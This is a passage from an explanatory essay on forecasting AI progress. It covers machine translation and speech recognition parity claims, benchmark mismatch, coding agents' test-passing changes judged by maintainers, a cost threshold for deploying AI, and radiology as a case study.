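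Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the test's inputs and judges in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). They point out that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English articles for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, so translating it back into English is easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. Judges ranked three versions of each sentence, from Microsoft, Google and a human translator. They ranked the human version significantly above Microsoft's when the sentence was originally Chinese, but there was no significant difference when it was originally English.

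Professional translators also agreed with one another more than the other judges did, and they distinguished human from machine translations more clearly. The human translations contained mistakes too, so the baseline was weaker than "human parity" suggests.

Neither retest contradicts Microsoft's measurement. The system matched that human translation when crowd workers judged isolated sentences and half of the sentences were being translated back into their original language. Each of those conditions favoured the machine, and probably few people who read about "human parity" in 2018 knew about them. Similar doubts apply to parity claims in speech recognition from the same period.

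### Machines and translators in 2025 and 2026

The main public evaluation of translation systems, held every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), had adopted most of what the critics wanted by 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that used whole documents written by people in their own language. Professional annotators marked the errors in the translations. For news, speech and social media, the test included only the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate.

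Even so, at least one system did better than the human translators in 9 of 15 language pairs. In the other six, the human translations were in the top group, whose members the judges couldn't reliably tell apart in quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs. The objections of 2018 no longer apply to this kind of result, and for many kinds of text it is strong evidence that machines had caught up with the translators an organisation would normally hire.

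The texts still covered only part of a translator's work. Literature was the easiest category, but its English text consisted of two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site. Speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts available to the systems contained errors.

Automatic metrics ranked the systems quite differently. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on them in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best systems. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that this could happen. Some systems generate many translations and keep the one with the best automatic score, so an automatic ranking may favour them.

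Such metrics are nearly useless for choosing among good translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six of them picked the human judges' favourite from eight translations in the 2025 evaluation. They did so between 11% and 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, but the best of them picked the favourite only 22% of the time in Chinese and 37% in Russian.

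For 2026, the organisers dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have people judge nearly every system (WMT26, 2026). They also planned to count ignoring an instruction, such as a request for a formal tone, as a translation error. They rewrote the brief for the human translators, encouraged them to start from machine output and correct it, and left many language pairs with no human translation.

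*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from the published human judgments. People who translated from scratch came first among 44 entries. People who corrected machine output came eighth or second, depending on how the scores were averaged. A spoken document counted as one passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. As a result, spoken texts made up about 20% of the passages that judges scored for the team's own entry but 66% of the documents, so speech counts for much more in an average over documents than in an average over passages.

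The ranking is rough, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs and judges scored different entries on partly different texts. The languages, texts, scoring and translators' brief had also changed since 2025, so the ranking doesn't show that translators overtook the machines again within a year. Better human translations could explain much of the difference, in which case parity depends partly on how carefully somebody hires and briefs the translators.

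*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave people who corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while people who translated from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Anyone relying on that ranking would think that many machines had overtaken unaided translators.

Kanojia and colleagues used automatic metrics to choose among as many as 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases, the metrics chose a translation in the wrong language. They chose Russian translations for 51 of the 198 documents meant for Kazakh, because fluent Russian scored higher than correct Kazakh. One metric rated TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model from Google, the best of seven model families. But when human judges scored the selected translations, those from TranslateGemma averaged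 54 out of 100, while those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 80. The metrics could separate usable translations from broken ones, which was most of what was needed when machine translation was poor, but they gave little help in choosing among the best.

By most reasonable standards, machine translation has arrived for plain written text in widely used languages. It is weaker when the meaning depends on something outside the text. In the 2026 judgments, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot.

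### Code that passes its tests

Software also has a mismatch between passing tests and producing work that experts accept. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a problem as solved if the agent's code passes automated tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 agent-written changes. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed.

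Maintainers are also somewhat inconsistent. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. The estimate of about half allows for this inconsistency.

Automated tests check whether the code does certain things. A maintainer also has to judge whether it breaks something else, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of problems and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, only 35% of its attempts are ready to use. The test score would then make the agent look twice as useful as it is.

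METR's comparison was also harder than ordinary work in one respect. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's objections and try again. The agents dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the share of rejected changes may well be lower now.

### When tests understate ability

Evaluation mismatch can also make a capability look further away than it is, which is the more worrying error if the capability is dangerous. This often happens when a test saturates, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much progress. *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's newest model and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 94.1 on FLORES-200 for translation into and out of Chinese. On translation between Mandarin and five other languages spoken in China, including Tibetan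 and Uyghur, Tencent's model scored 83.9 and OpenAI's scored 92.1, a large difference in ability that the standard test had not shown.

Human translations can also limit the quality a test can measure. If a metric rewards similarity to a human translation, a machine that improves on that translation will lose points. This mattered little when machine translation was poor, but in 2025 at least one system beat the human version in nine of 15 language pairs.

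Human judges can miss improvements as well. *Hy-MT3* also describes an experiment in which ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points, and when choosing between two translations of the same text, they agreed with experts only about 55% of the time. Judges this inconsistent would need to score many texts to detect a small improvement. One response is to ask for finer judgments, as in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), for which experts annotated nearly 4,000 segments translated from English into Russian, taken only from the human version and the seven best of 13 systems.

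Another response is to use harder texts, as the 2025 evaluation did. These give good systems room to improve again, but they can make the test harder than the job. The organisers kept only the 10% of their speech excerpts that looked most difficult. Most people who want a video translated have an easier one, so a system's score on those excerpts probably understates how well it would serve them. A forecaster who doesn't know how the testers chose the texts can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

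## The view that a method was missing, and the case of speech recognition

Better tests can correct a forecast, but they don't improve the translations. Good machine translation still took about fifty years after the ALPAC report, perhaps because nobody yet had a method that could produce it. Researchers may have lacked the right idea, or enough data and computing power to make a known idea work.

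On this view, work on the old method improves results for years, and then the results level off. Suppose engineers have a way of transcribing speech that will always get at least 15% of words wrong, however carefully they tune it. They start at 40%, and every three years they remove half of the errors above that floor. The error rate falls to 27.5%, then 21.3%, 18.1% and 16.6%. The old method will never reach 5%, although a straight line through the first three years would put that a little over eight years from the start. When the error rate reaches 5% depends on when somebody finds a better method.

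A march of nines also flattens on an ordinary chart, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right. The fraction of failures eliminated each year is more informative. With steady work, it should stay about the same if rare errors are the problem, whereas it shrinks towards zero if the method is the limit.

Speech recognition is a good test of the view that a method was missing, because the field changed its method and its researchers recorded forecasts before and after the change.

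### How the older systems worked

A recogniser has to find the words w that best explain a recording a. From the 1980s until about 2010, most systems looked for the words with the largest value of

P(w) × P(a | w)

The first factor is how likely people are to say those words. The second is how likely those words are to produce that sound. Suppose a caller says "book a table" on a bad line, and the sound fits "cable" better, with a score of 0.6 against 0.4 for "table". But after "book a", the next word is "table" with probability 0.02 and "cable" with probability 0.0001. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.008 for "table" and 0.00006 for "cable", so the system correctly picks "table".

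The first factor came from n-grams, which are counts of short word sequences. A three-word model predicts each word from the two before it. That works for "book a table" but not for "The baker dropped the sack, and the flour went everywhere." "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, and the two words before them, "and the", don't help tell them apart. Counting longer sequences soon becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 30,000 words already allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, most of which never appear in any collection of text.

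The second factor came from hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM treats each speech sound as a short chain of states, typically its beginning, middle and end. The system cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second, and at each slice the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next. Each state has a statistical description of how its slices usually sound. The states are "hidden" because the system has only the sound and must infer them.

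An HMM assumes that each slice depends only on the current state. In real speech, the slices have much more in common, because they all come from one person, whose accent or head cold affects every slice.

These methods greatly improved speech recognition. In August 1997 IBM began selling a program for dictating ordinary continuous speech for $99, microphone included, according to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. But when Lippmann (1997) compared machines with human listeners on six collections of speech in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, the machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

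### The levelling-off and what ended it

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" with about 20% of words wrong. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* summarised the argument and objected that speech recognition was doing well on phones, where people mostly need short commands. Many researchers shared Fortner's worry about the methods. By Moore's account, the consensus at a large speech conference in September 2003 was that current approaches were "running out of steam".

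Lost funding may explain some of the flat line. DARPA, the US defence research agency, cancelled its main speech programme in March 2005, halfway through its five years. Products may also have kept improving. Dragon, a dictation program, had four new versions between 2004 and 2012 that were advertised as 25%, 20%, 15% and 20% more accurate than the version before. If those figures are reductions in errors, they combine to a cut of about 60% (1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80). But they are sales claims, and transcribing one user whose voice the program has learned is easier than transcribing strangers on the telephone.

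The breakthrough came in August 2011, when Microsoft announced a word error rate of 18.5% on recorded telephone calls using a deep neural network. It reported a 33% improvement over the older approach, which implies that the older approach got about 28% of words wrong. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in every layer. At first, these networks replaced only the part of an HMM that matched slices of sound to states. A network could take in a longer stretch of sound and learn for itself which patterns mattered.

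Researchers then switched to networks for predicting words. A recurrent network carries information forward from word to word, so the mention of the baker's sack can still influence the choice of "flour" several words later. It also represents similar words by similar numbers, so what it learns about "table" partly applies to "desk".

Error rates on Switchboard, a standard collection of phone calls between strangers, had seemed stuck for most of a decade. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) recount in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that the rates then fell from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years, a total cut of nearly 60%.

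### Microsoft's parity claim and IBM's reply

The 5.8% figure came from Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. To measure human performance, the Microsoft team slipped the test calls into a weekly batch for its usual transcription contractor. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript.

| | Switchboard (strangers on a set topic) | CallHome (friends and family) |
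|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Each test has a little over 21,000 words, so Microsoft's lead on Switchboard came to about 21 words.

IBM's human error rates are lower because Saon and colleagues measured more careful transcription. They used three transcribers with good records, who listened to the audio three or four times, and had a fourth person check the results. Against those rates, IBM's system was close to human on Switchboard and far behind on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data.

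Both companies' measurements can be correct, since human accuracy depends on how carefully the transcribers work. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), calls the human error rate "a moving target".

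Microsoft's system is also useful for judging the missing-method view, because it was only partly converted to neural networks. It still used HMM states and n-grams, with the n-grams producing 500 candidate transcripts that neural networks then reranked. For one of its sound-matching networks, adding neural word prediction cut the Switchboard error rate by 23%, from 8.6% to 6.6%. Increasing the training recordings from 300 hours to 2,000 brought a smaller reduction of 14%, from 7.7% to 6.6%.

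### Clean and difficult speech in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of speech recognition systems, covered 86 systems by 27 March 2026. The best average error rate on short English clips was 5.42%, for a model from the AI company Cohere. On longer recordings, the best was 7.32%, for a model from ElevenLabs. The scores exclude punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um".

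The averages hide a wide range. Cohere (2026) reports these results for its model:

| Speech | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 1.25% |
| Audiobooks, noisier recordings | 2.37% |
| TED talks | 2.49% |
| European Parliament speeches | 5.87% |
| Meetings with several speakers | 8.15% |
| Company earnings calls, with many accents | 10.84% |

In ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, an error rate of 1.25% means about 19 wrong words, and 10.84% means about 163. A reader could correct the first transcript in a minute or two. Some competitors do better on the earnings calls, which are the hardest material, and IBM's model has an error rate of 8.48% on them. But none of the leading models does nearly as well on the calls as it does on audiobooks.

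Even these figures may make the systems look more accurate than they are. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, examined 11 open models on the European Parliament recordings. They estimate that about 3% of the words in the official transcripts are wrong, affecting 40% of the clips. For example, a transcript may leave out the "Thank you" before "Mr. President". The highest-scoring open models tended to reproduce such mistakes, although the recording contradicted them. Some could even supply a number that the researchers had silenced in the recording.

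This is the same evaluation mismatch seen in translation. A transcriber who wrote down exactly what people said would lose about three points. Overlap with the training data probably contributes too, since 40% of the test speakers in the commonly used version of the parliamentary collection also appear in the training set. Lebryk and colleagues found that the models mostly transcribed new speakers faithfully, so the habit of departing from the spoken words inflates scores but does little harm elsewhere.

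Transcription of clear speech from one person is now accurate. Transcription of meetings and accented calls is much better than it was in 2010, but its error rate of 8% to 11% is too high for rare situations alone to explain. The next large gain there could come from more varied recordings, or it could require another change of method.

### Five surveys of the people doing the work

Moore surveyed speech researchers every six years, and the results are the best long record of predicted dates slipping in any of these fields. The first twelve statements in the survey stayed the same throughout, so the answers show how researchers' expectations shifted as the technology changed.

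| Survey | Respondents | Median, twelve statements | Slip rate since last survey | Median, matching a human transcriber | Slip rate since last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | – | 2020 | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 1.67 | 2030 | 1.67 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 1.33 | 2035 | 0.83 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | −0.50 | 2030 | −0.83 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0.83 | 2030 | 0 |

After three surveys, *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011) concluded that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". It was actually getting further away from 1997 to 2009, when the slip rate was 1.5, meaning that predicted dates moved back 1.5 years for each year that passed. From 2009 to 2021 the rate was only 0.17.

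Ten of the twelve statements had a median date in every survey. The slip rate for all ten was lower after 2009 than before, even for booking flights by voice, so the change does not come from one or two odd statements. The other two had a median of "never" until 2021. One was that nobody would need speech research any more, and the other was that people would often miss work because they were hoarse from talking to computers.

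The timing fits the missing-method view well, because Microsoft's neural-network result falls between the 2009 and 2015 surveys. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% in 1997 to a peak of 28% in 2009, just before that result, then fell to 17% and finally 2%. Moore and Marxer report that in 2009 respondents' optimism was unrelated to how long they had worked in the field.

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Moore and Marxer suggest that confidence rose partly because of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple put on its phones in October 2011. That was two months after Microsoft's announcement, so the announcement can't have contributed much to Siri's launch. Slip rates also tend to fall as milestones are reached, because forecasters no longer push back the dates for those milestones.

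The last survey needs particular caution because it had only 21 respondents, each about 5% of the sample, and people who answer an online survey may be unusually keen. The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In 2015, predictions of when machines would match a human transcriber ranged from 2013, which had already passed, to 2136.

In 2021 the median forecast for that statement was still nine years away, although Microsoft had announced human parity five years earlier. Most respondents evidently didn't think the announcement settled the matter. As with cars, much of the apparent delay depends on which promise one means. The 1997 forecast of 2020 was four years too late if Microsoft's announcement counts, but too early if a system must also match an average transcriber on meetings and strong accents.

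### Who named the missing piece beforehand

The claim that a field lacked a certain method is more convincing if somebody made it before the breakthrough, because it is easy to make afterward.

In 2003 the survey added two statements that come close to this question. One was that most systems would completely abandon HMMs, and the other was that most would completely abandon n-grams. That year, 41% of respondents answered "never" for HMMs and 47% for n-grams, and the median dates were 2040 and 2100. By 2021 nobody answered "never", and the medians had moved to 2025 and 2030.

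In their recent comparison, Srivastav and colleagues sort open systems by type of neural network and have no category for HMMs. If those systems are typical, the field dropped HMMs about 15 years earlier than the median forecast from 2003. The same experts predicted products too early and the end of HMMs far too late, as one would expect if new methods are hard to foresee.

Some people did say that the existing approach was inadequate. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, worked out how much recorded speech it would take to make errors disappear. In published results on broadcast news, the error rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of training speech:

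1. With 8 hours of speech, a system got 26.4% of words wrong, and with 140 hours it got 21.0% wrong.
2. That is 5.4 points for 17.5 times the data, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase.
3. Removing the remaining 21 points would therefore take nearly five more tenfold increases, which comes to about 10 million hours.

Different data gave lower totals, down to 600,000 hours. By Moore's rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours of speech, and understands it well. After the same amount, the machines would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that the field needed "a change in approach" that would learn more from each hour of speech, but didn't identify one.

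Hervé Bourlard came closer in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995). He argued that researchers had tuned the leading methods for so long that almost any really new idea would do worse at first, so a field that rewarded only lower error rates would throw good ideas away. The idea he had in mind was combining neural networks with HMMs, which he had worked on for years. A few years later, in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues described a news transcription system that combined the two, and studied how network size and the amount of training data interacted. Their approach was roughly the right idea, more than ten years early.

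This was a minority view, and it had distinguished opponents. In 1987 Dennis Klatt, a leading speech scientist at MIT, said privately that neural networks would lead nowhere. In 1996 Frederick Jelinek, who had pioneered the statistical approach at IBM, thought hidden Markov models were probably perfect for their task, "like the wheel, the building crane or silicon".

Others thought something else was missing. In 1986, Moore and John Bridle thought that accurate recognition in harsh conditions would very probably need a mathematically rigorous theory of speech patterns. No such theory arrived, and the networks worked without one. In 1969, John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, wrote that people recognise speech because "they have a general sense of what a conversation is about". His view looks better today, since at least six of the ten best systems on short English clips in March 2026 used a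 language model trained on large amounts of text to write the transcript. But Cohere's model, which ranked first, did not, so broad knowledge from text may help less than Pierce's remark suggests.

People proposed so many candidates for the missing method that somebody was likely to be right. The advance warnings show that informed people knew a method was missing, which is useful to a forecaster. But the warnings would not have helped a forecaster much to predict the date or to choose between neural networks and a theory of speech.

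### What would count against the view

The strongest evidence against the view that a method was missing would be that speech recognition errors fell at the same rate before and after the method changed in 2011. The new method would then be just one more improvement in a long series.

Church (2003), in *Speech and language processing*, mentions arguments for "consistent progress over decades" in speech, but also expected major dislocations. Moore measured progress by the amount of background noise that would reduce a human listener's accuracy to a machine's. On that scale, machines gained about 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 a year overall. At the slower rate, closing a 10-decibel gap would take 50 years.

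In the telephone results, by contrast, about 20% of words were wrong for most of the 2000s, and then error rates fell by more than half in a few years. The tests and the amounts of training data varied, and the end of DARPA's programme makes the flat part harder to interpret, but the change in pace is too large for these problems to explain. Within a few years of speech recognition, translation also switched to neural networks and improved abruptly. Two fields with different tests and customers are unlikely to have sped up together by coincidence.

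A better objection is that HMMs kept improving with more data. On Moore's straight line, each tenfold increase in data removed the same number of errors. Amounts of data that seemed fantastic in 2003 are now ordinary. OpenAI trained the first version of its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings. Moore's line for broadcast news, extended that far, reaches an error rate of about 5%, which is respectable even now. The line probably would have bent over nearly 5,000 times as much data, but nobody knows. Still, the possibility that it would have held means that some of the credit given to neural networks belongs to the data.

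Greater computing power also deserves some of the credit. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic designs of their networks had long been known, but training them on a single graphics processor would have taken many weeks or even months. Spreading the work over many processors cut that to between one and three weeks, which the team considered critical. Researchers working on Bourlard's idea in the 1990s had no comparable computing power.

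If the missing piece was mostly computing, the delay was more predictable than it would have been if a method were missing, because the price of computing had been falling fairly regularly for decades. A forecaster in 2003 could have estimated when large networks would become affordable. But to conclude that they were worth the money, the forecaster would have had to side with Bourlard against most of the field.

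## The view that usefulness begins at a threshold, and the case of radiology

A new method can make a system more capable without giving anyone a reason to use it. Neural networks made speech recognition far more accurate after 2011, but ten years later speech researchers still didn't expect most people to book flights by talking to a machine before 2030.

On this view, even large improvements lead to hardly any use until a system reaches its deployment threshold, the level of performance at which it becomes worth using. Suppose a translation program goes from 30 serious errors per contract to three. If a lawyer still has to compare every clause with the original, the law firm saves no time. The program can therefore improve rapidly for years while hardly anyone uses it.

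### Deriving the threshold

Take a job that somebody does over and over, and that an AI system could do instead. Five quantities decide whether using the system pays:

- a, the minutes it saves per job
- c, the minutes somebody spends checking its output
- p, the share of jobs in which it makes an error
- d, the share of those errors that the checking catches
- L, the minutes lost for each error that slips through

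Errors slip through in a share p(1 − d) of all jobs, and each one costs L minutes. The average gain per job is therefore

a − c − p(1 − d)L

Use pays when this is above zero, which means

p < (a − c) ÷ ((1 − d)L)

Suppose the system saves ten minutes, checking takes two, and the checker catches half of the errors. The highest acceptable error rate then depends entirely on what an uncaught error costs:

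| Minutes lost per uncaught error | Invented example | Use pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A muddled paragraph in an internal note | Any rate is acceptable |
| 100 | A wrong figure that colleagues have to trace | 16% |
| 1,000 | A software bug that takes two days to find | 1.6% |
| 8,000 | A mistake that costs more than three weeks' work | 0.2% |

In the first row the formula gives a limit of 160%. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so by this formula even a system that is always wrong could be worth using. That seems odd, and it happens partly because the formula leaves out the time it takes to correct a caught error. If each correction takes ten minutes, the limit in the first row falls to 80%, but the limit in the last row hardly changes.

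An error rate of 0.2% is about 2.7 nines of reliability, and each tenfold increase in L requires one more nine. If each nine takes two years to achieve, making errors ten times as harmful delays use of the same system by two years.

Progress can then be invisible for a long time. Suppose the error rate starts at 12.8% and halves every two years, and an uncaught error costs 8,000 minutes. After ten years the system makes 32 times fewer errors, but its users still lose eight minutes per job. Two years later it breaks even, and two years after that it saves four minutes per job.

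Users can also cross the threshold without a better system by checking its work for longer. At an error rate of 0.5%, the two-minute check loses 12 minutes per job on average, while a six-minute check that catches 95% of errors saves two minutes. Users can also give the system only the jobs it does well, as Waymo did by limiting where its cars drive, but they have to know which jobs those are. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. Users can safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it handles, while the second is close to useless for automation. The benchmarks Narayanan's team examined gave both kinds the same score.

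The formula also assumes that whoever saves the time suffers from the errors. If a company keeps the savings while its customers suffer from the errors, the company will start using the system too early. Attackers may have even lower thresholds.

### Invention and adoption

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. They separate the invention of methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products. Adoption and diffusion come later, and each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with software. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the innovation.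 In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor. The last stage, adaptation, might bring extremely personalised software.

Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

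The formula leaves out the time that kind of reorganisation takes, which is the same however many jobs follow. If it takes 4,000 minutes to set up a system that then saves four minutes per job, the owner needs 1,000 jobs to recover the time. An office that does ten jobs a week would wait about two years, while one that does 500 would wait two weeks.

Narayanan restated the argument in a keynote to machine learning researchers in July 2026. He said that much of AI's economic potential already exists, and that no particular laboratory advance will release it. The obstacles, in his view, are unreliability, the work of fitting models into existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. He expects people to deal with them over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving.

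Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on. Critics of AI optimism often say only that clinical trials will limit how fast AI can produce new medicines. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether drug testing can be made faster. People can lower a threshold that depends on institutions by changing those institutions, and a forecast based on today's threshold will then predict too late a date.

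### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has since won a Nobel Prize in Physics, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both deadlines have passed.

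On narrow tests, software caught up with radiologists almost at once. *CheXNet* (2017), by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford, compared a neural network with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. The network had an F1 score of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But as with the translation tests, the test did not match the normal job. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray normally looks for anything wrong, and the four in the test had no patient histories or earlier scans.

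A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening gives much better evidence, because it took place in ordinary practice. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening, and reported results in 2023. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, and most of the low-risk images went to only one radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group.

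In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for software to replace. If that radiologist still has to examine the whole image, checking the software's marks is extra work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools "can slow radiology down". Radiologists have to follow up each detection and work out whether it is real. In the formula, a is close to zero while c is not, so the tool can't save time however low its error rate is. It may still be worth having if it catches cancers that the radiologist would miss, but the benefit is then better care, and hospitals shouldn't expect to need fewer doctors.

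Reading images is also only part of the job. In a study published in 2013, Dhanoa and colleagues followed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that the radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. Much of the rest went on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software reduced the reading time to zero and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56), which would be a large gain but far from enough to make the profession obsolete.

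The law raises the threshold further. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised roughly a thousand AI devices for radiology, nearly all to assist a doctor. A manufacturer that wanted its software to work alone would need much stronger evidence. Federal rules also required a qualified doctor to interpret mammograms. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for it, so a hospital that let software report alone would have to settle who is liable if the software missed a cancer.

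Liability can also make the assisting tools slower to use. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to spend longer on each false alarm.

But regulation is only part of the explanation. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. European hospitals have therefore been legally able to automate part of radiologists' work for four years, but they still employ radiologists to do most of it.

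The job market for radiologists has strengthened, contrary to what Hinton's advice implied. Narayanan says their employment has grown. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

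Other staff may be an even tighter constraint. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 technologists to operate imaging scanners in the San Francisco Bay Area. Where technologists are the bottleneck, reading the images faster won't get more patients scanned.

Rising employment doesn't prove that the software is poor. When a task gets cheaper, people often want more of it, so the software could raise both a hospital's output and its payroll. Narayanan thinks this increased demand is one reason the number of radiologists has grown. Hinton's forecast should therefore be judged separately from his advice. Telling people to stop training as radiologists was plainly bad advice. The forecast about accuracy came true within a few years for some narrow tasks, but those tasks are far from everything a radiologist looks for. Hinton told *The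 New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI systems could detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and that some drafted a preliminary interpretation. Wu warns that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If trainees rely on the software and never learn to read scans unaided, the share of errors caught, d, will fall. The software will then have to become more accurate just to remain worth using.

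### When a rival removes the milestone

The minutes a system saves depend on what people would otherwise do, so the saving can shrink without any change in the system. Suppose booking a flight through a telephone agent takes 12 minutes and a perfect voice system would take six, saving six minutes. Then airlines put their timetables on websites, where booking takes four minutes. Even a perfect voice system would now take two minutes longer than the website.

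Something like this happened to one of the milestones in Moore's surveys of speech researchers. The statement was that automatic airline reservation by voice over the telephone would be the norm. The share of respondents answering "never" rose from survey to survey, while their doubts about the technology itself were easing by 2015:

| Share answering "never" | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
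| Booking flights by voice is the norm | 5% | 14% | 37% | 41% | 5% |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes and take it for a person | 30% | 34% | 36% | 5% | 0% |
| Recognition is as accurate as an average transcriber | 9% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 0% |

Between 2009 and 2015, the researchers became much more confident that a machine could hold the conversation, but slightly less confident that anybody would use one to book a flight. Moore and Marxer report that those who explained their answers said websites were easier to use for this task. Many respondents said more generally that speech technology might work and still go unused because another interface was faster or more private. In the same survey, 44% said speech would never replace typed web searches.

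The fall to 5% in 2021 is weak evidence of a reversal, because 5% of that small survey is one person. That group also rarely answered "never" to any question. The share who thought people would never miss work because they were hoarse from talking to computers all day fell from 76% to 10% in the same six years. The answers about flights probably reflect this general optimism more than any new interest in booking by telephone.

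When a rival technology makes a milestone unnecessary, the field's record looks worse than it was. Over the first four surveys, the median predicted date for booking flights by voice moved from 2007 to 2032, a slip rate of 1.4. Most of that movement came after websites had become a good alternative, so it reflects the forecasters' mistakes about travellers and airlines rather than slow progress in speech recognition.

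### How quickly firms and the public have taken up AI

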